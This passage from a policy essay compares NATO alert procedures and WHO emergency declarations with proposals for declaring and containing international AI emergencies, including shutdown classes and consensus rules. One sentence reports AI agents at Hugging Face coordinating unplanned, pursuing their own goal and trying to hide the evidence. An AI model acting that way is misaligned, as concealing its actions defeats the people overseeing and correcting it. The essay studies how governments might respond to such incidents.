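| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost |

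Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could build circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. That is plausible for class 0, where one company switches off its own system. A class 2 shutdown would need several governments to give up control over their networks in advance, and in 1962 not all NATO members were willing to do so even for their fishing boats and lorries. He sets aside the geopolitical problems and the problems of detecting and verifying an incident.

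The classes also assume that responders can tell an accident from an adversary in time. The agents at Hugging Face coordinated in a way nobody had planned, which resembles an accident, but they also pursued their own goal and tried to hide the evidence, as an adversary would. Officials might have spent the first day arguing over how to classify the incident.

Advance authority suits small steps better than large ones. Suppose that pausing one training run needlessly does one unit of harm and pausing it in time prevents 99. By the threshold formula from the 1975 model, staff should then pause if there is a 1 per cent chance that the warning is real. If a national power cut would do nine times as much harm in a false alarm as it would prevent in a real one, officials should wait until they are 90 per cent sure. Few governments would let an automatic system decide to cut the power.

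Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful, for instance by securing food and medicine supplies that do not depend on the network. He argues that leaders will approve a shutdown more readily if they think they can manage the damage. In the formula, reducing the harm from a false alarm lowers the threshold. NATO's equivalent would have been a call-up that barely disturbed civilian life, which its members never achieved.

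### Reservations, national action and exercises

A government could state in advance which AI measures it would carry out only after a further decision. For example, it might agree to share test results automatically but reserve the right to decide whether to shut down a data centre. Others could then plan without counting on the reserved measures. There seems to be no prominent proposal for such a list, though some plans contain reservations under another name. Gomez and colleagues rely on existing rules to exclude whole subjects, such as military AI, and therefore discarded a case about the reported use of AI to select targets in war.

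That example suggests the device could fail, because a reservation for military systems would cover some of the most dangerous uses, and a government could describe a civilian project as military so that the reservation covered it too. A rival could also use a precise list to predict how a country would behave in a crisis. NATO's members had less reason to worry about this because they shared their lists with allies.

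Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, also supports national action before consensus. On 7 October 2026 she published a six-point plan for AI that, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*, would require independent audits before covered models are released and continuous testing afterwards. The plan includes a crisis line to Beijing, but the American safeguards would not depend on China's agreement.

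Six days later, around 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems and keep a register of serious security incidents. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reported that they wanted developers to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked on the formal international system. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said the previous Friday that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, so one of the most likely supporters of a new body did not see an urgent need for it.

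The incentives for acting first differ from those within NATO. If West Germany called up reservists early, it made itself and its neighbours safer. A country that stops its own AI companies bears all the losses itself, while other countries share the gain in safety, and it may fall behind a rival that continues. It also cannot recall an open model that people elsewhere have downloaded. Defensive steps are easier to take alone, because a country that secures its hospitals and power stations against AI agents benefits whatever others do. Bessent has argued for more attention to protecting such systems.

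Exercises could reveal some of these problems before a crisis. Gomez and colleagues say that rehearsals with participants from different organisations would strengthen their findings, since people might classify the same incident differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how prepared states are, including whether each has an emergency plan that covers AI and whether it has held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024.

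These are sensible questions, but a country could satisfy them with a drill for computer technicians. The assessment relies mainly on published material such as official notices and exercise reports, so it might also miss a secret exercise with ministers. A useful AI exercise would include the slow decisions that NATO's exercises often skipped. It would give real officials an ambiguous report about another country's model and measure how long they took to agree on a response. OpenAI's agents found technical faults in September that people had missed, but they could not have found out whether the American and Chinese governments would answer each other's calls.

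### An emergency that one official can declare

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare an emergency without any government's consent. Under the binding International Health Regulations, its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected countries and taking advice from a committee of experts, which cannot block the decision either.

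| Outbreak | Before the declaration | Emergency declared | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | Outbreak took hold almost five months earlier; warnings from about May to July 2014 | 8 August 2014 | Nearly a quarter of countries broke the rules with travel bans and similar measures |
| COVID-19 | Experts met on 22 and 23 January 2020 without agreeing | 30 January 2020 | Many countries did little in February |
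| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | Virus probably spreading from February or March 2026; Congo declared an outbreak on 15 May | 17 May 2026 | More than 11,000 infections within six months |

In 2014 WHO had warnings about Ebola and the authority to act on them. Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015) reported that a team of experts could not explain why the warnings of May to July had not produced an adequate response. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel's final report (2015) found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. PBS Frontline's *Ebola Outbreak Exposed “Organizational Failings” at WHO* reported that the panel thought there had been a hope that "good diplomacy" could manage the crisis without a larger emergency effort. This resembles the Western allies' restraint before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, although that case involved 15 governments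 and this one involved a single agency under one official.

Not all governments then followed WHO's advice. CIDRAP's *WHO independent panel calls out Ebola response flaws* reports the panel's count of countries that broke the regulations. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) adds that many of those countries' travel restrictions had no scientific justification.

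The delay over COVID-19 was much shorter. Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020) says that the expert committee failed to reach consensus at its first meeting. The Director-General travelled to Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, and the committee advised a declaration when it met again on 30 January. The Week (2021) reported that an independent panel later concluded WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. The Director-General had the power to decide alone, but he waited for the experts to agree, which brought back some of the delay that power was meant to avoid.

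The eight-day delay before WHO's declaration mattered less than what happened next. February 2020 was more than three times as long as that delay, and the same panel called it "a lost month", according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) reported the panel's earlier finding that every country with a likely case should have started containment measures immediately, but had not. Once WHO had raised the alarm, each government still had to decide whether to believe it and what to do.

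After the 2014 epidemic, the Ebola panel suggested an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO could sound an alarm before declaring a full emergency. WHO welcomed the report and said that member states could discuss the idea. The regulations have since gained a new stage, the "pandemic emergency", but it is above the existing one, so it does not make an early warning easier.

In May 2026 the WHO Director-General acted faster. He declared an emergency over Ebola two days after Congo declared an outbreak, before convening the expert committee. According to WHO (2026), no Director-General had previously declared an emergency without convening the committee first. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him.

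By then the virus had probably been spreading for six to 15 weeks, and a two-day decision could not recover that time. KIOS's *The Ebola outbreak is breaking records* (2026) gives several reasons why nobody had noticed the virus. Existing tests were not designed for this rare species of Ebola, the region was remote and at war, and American aid cuts may have weakened surveillance.

The quick declaration did not bring a quick response either. In mid-November the outbreak was still out of control, and donors had paid out less than half of the $2.9 billion they had pledged, according to *Congo's Ebola outbreak is spreading and killing at a record pace* (2026). Some health workers had not received their salaries since August. allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026) reported, though, that local teams and international agencies had brought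 most of the early centres of infection under control. War and distrust would have made this outbreak hard to stop under any decision rule, and a slower declaration might have made it worse.

The three cases show that long delays can happen without a veto. A veto could still have made them longer, since nobody knows how long nearly 200 governments would have taken to agree on each declaration. WHO's alarm is also a smaller step than a NATO alert, because it comes with recommendations, whereas a Reinforced Alert would have released troops and equipment that governments had set aside. An official who could declare an international AI emergency alone would, like WHO, rely on governments to act, and would need the US or Chinese government to stop a company in its territory.

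### Reasons to keep consensus

A false alarm about AI could be expensive, particularly if it led to the larger shutdowns that Gruetzemacher describes. WHO made its first emergency declaration over H1N1 influenza in April 2009 and declared a pandemic that June. The emergency declaration drew complaints about a costly false alarm. The outbreak was much milder than feared, but Chatham House notes that it may have killed 280,000 people worldwide, so it was not simply a false alarm. Still, a government that had closed its schools might have wanted another assessment of the threat.

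Asking every government is a weaker check on AI warnings than it appears. Most countries cannot test advanced models themselves, so 30 governments might all accept the same company's mistaken report. Requiring two or three institutes to confirm a result independently would protect better against error and take less time.

Consensus has a stronger claim to legitimacy. Closing data centres or restricting a widely used model would affect jobs, public services and military power, so governments that had no say in the decision could reasonably object. President Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme" suggests that the United States would not accept a majority vote on its own companies, and without its cooperation the vote would achieve little.

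States may also be more likely to carry out a decision they accepted. Finke assumes an agreement between NATO's members and China, and argues that practical constraints would do little to hold the great powers to it. They would comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputation by breaking their word. A country that had voted against a measure would not be breaking its word by ignoring it. Finke adds that reputation matters most when states expect to keep gaining from trade with one another, which he considers uncertain if only some of them have advanced AI.

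The 2014 Ebola outbreak limits this argument. Many countries that had accepted the health regulations years before broke them by imposing improper travel bans once they were frightened. Agreeing to a general rule did not guarantee that governments would follow it when it became burdensome. They might be more likely to keep an agreement made during the emergency, since they would know what they were agreeing to, but they would need time to make it.

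Knorr's 1963 idea of requiring consensus in peacetime and using a faster rule in war offers a partial solution to the delay. For AI, governments could agree unanimously on what counts as an emergency, then let a small group of technical institutes declare one and trigger limited measures, such as sharing evidence or suspending one model for a few days. Each government would still have a say in any larger measure. The arrangement would save time only if governments had already ordered their own companies and officials to comply with such a declaration, and a government could still withdraw that order when an emergency was declared.
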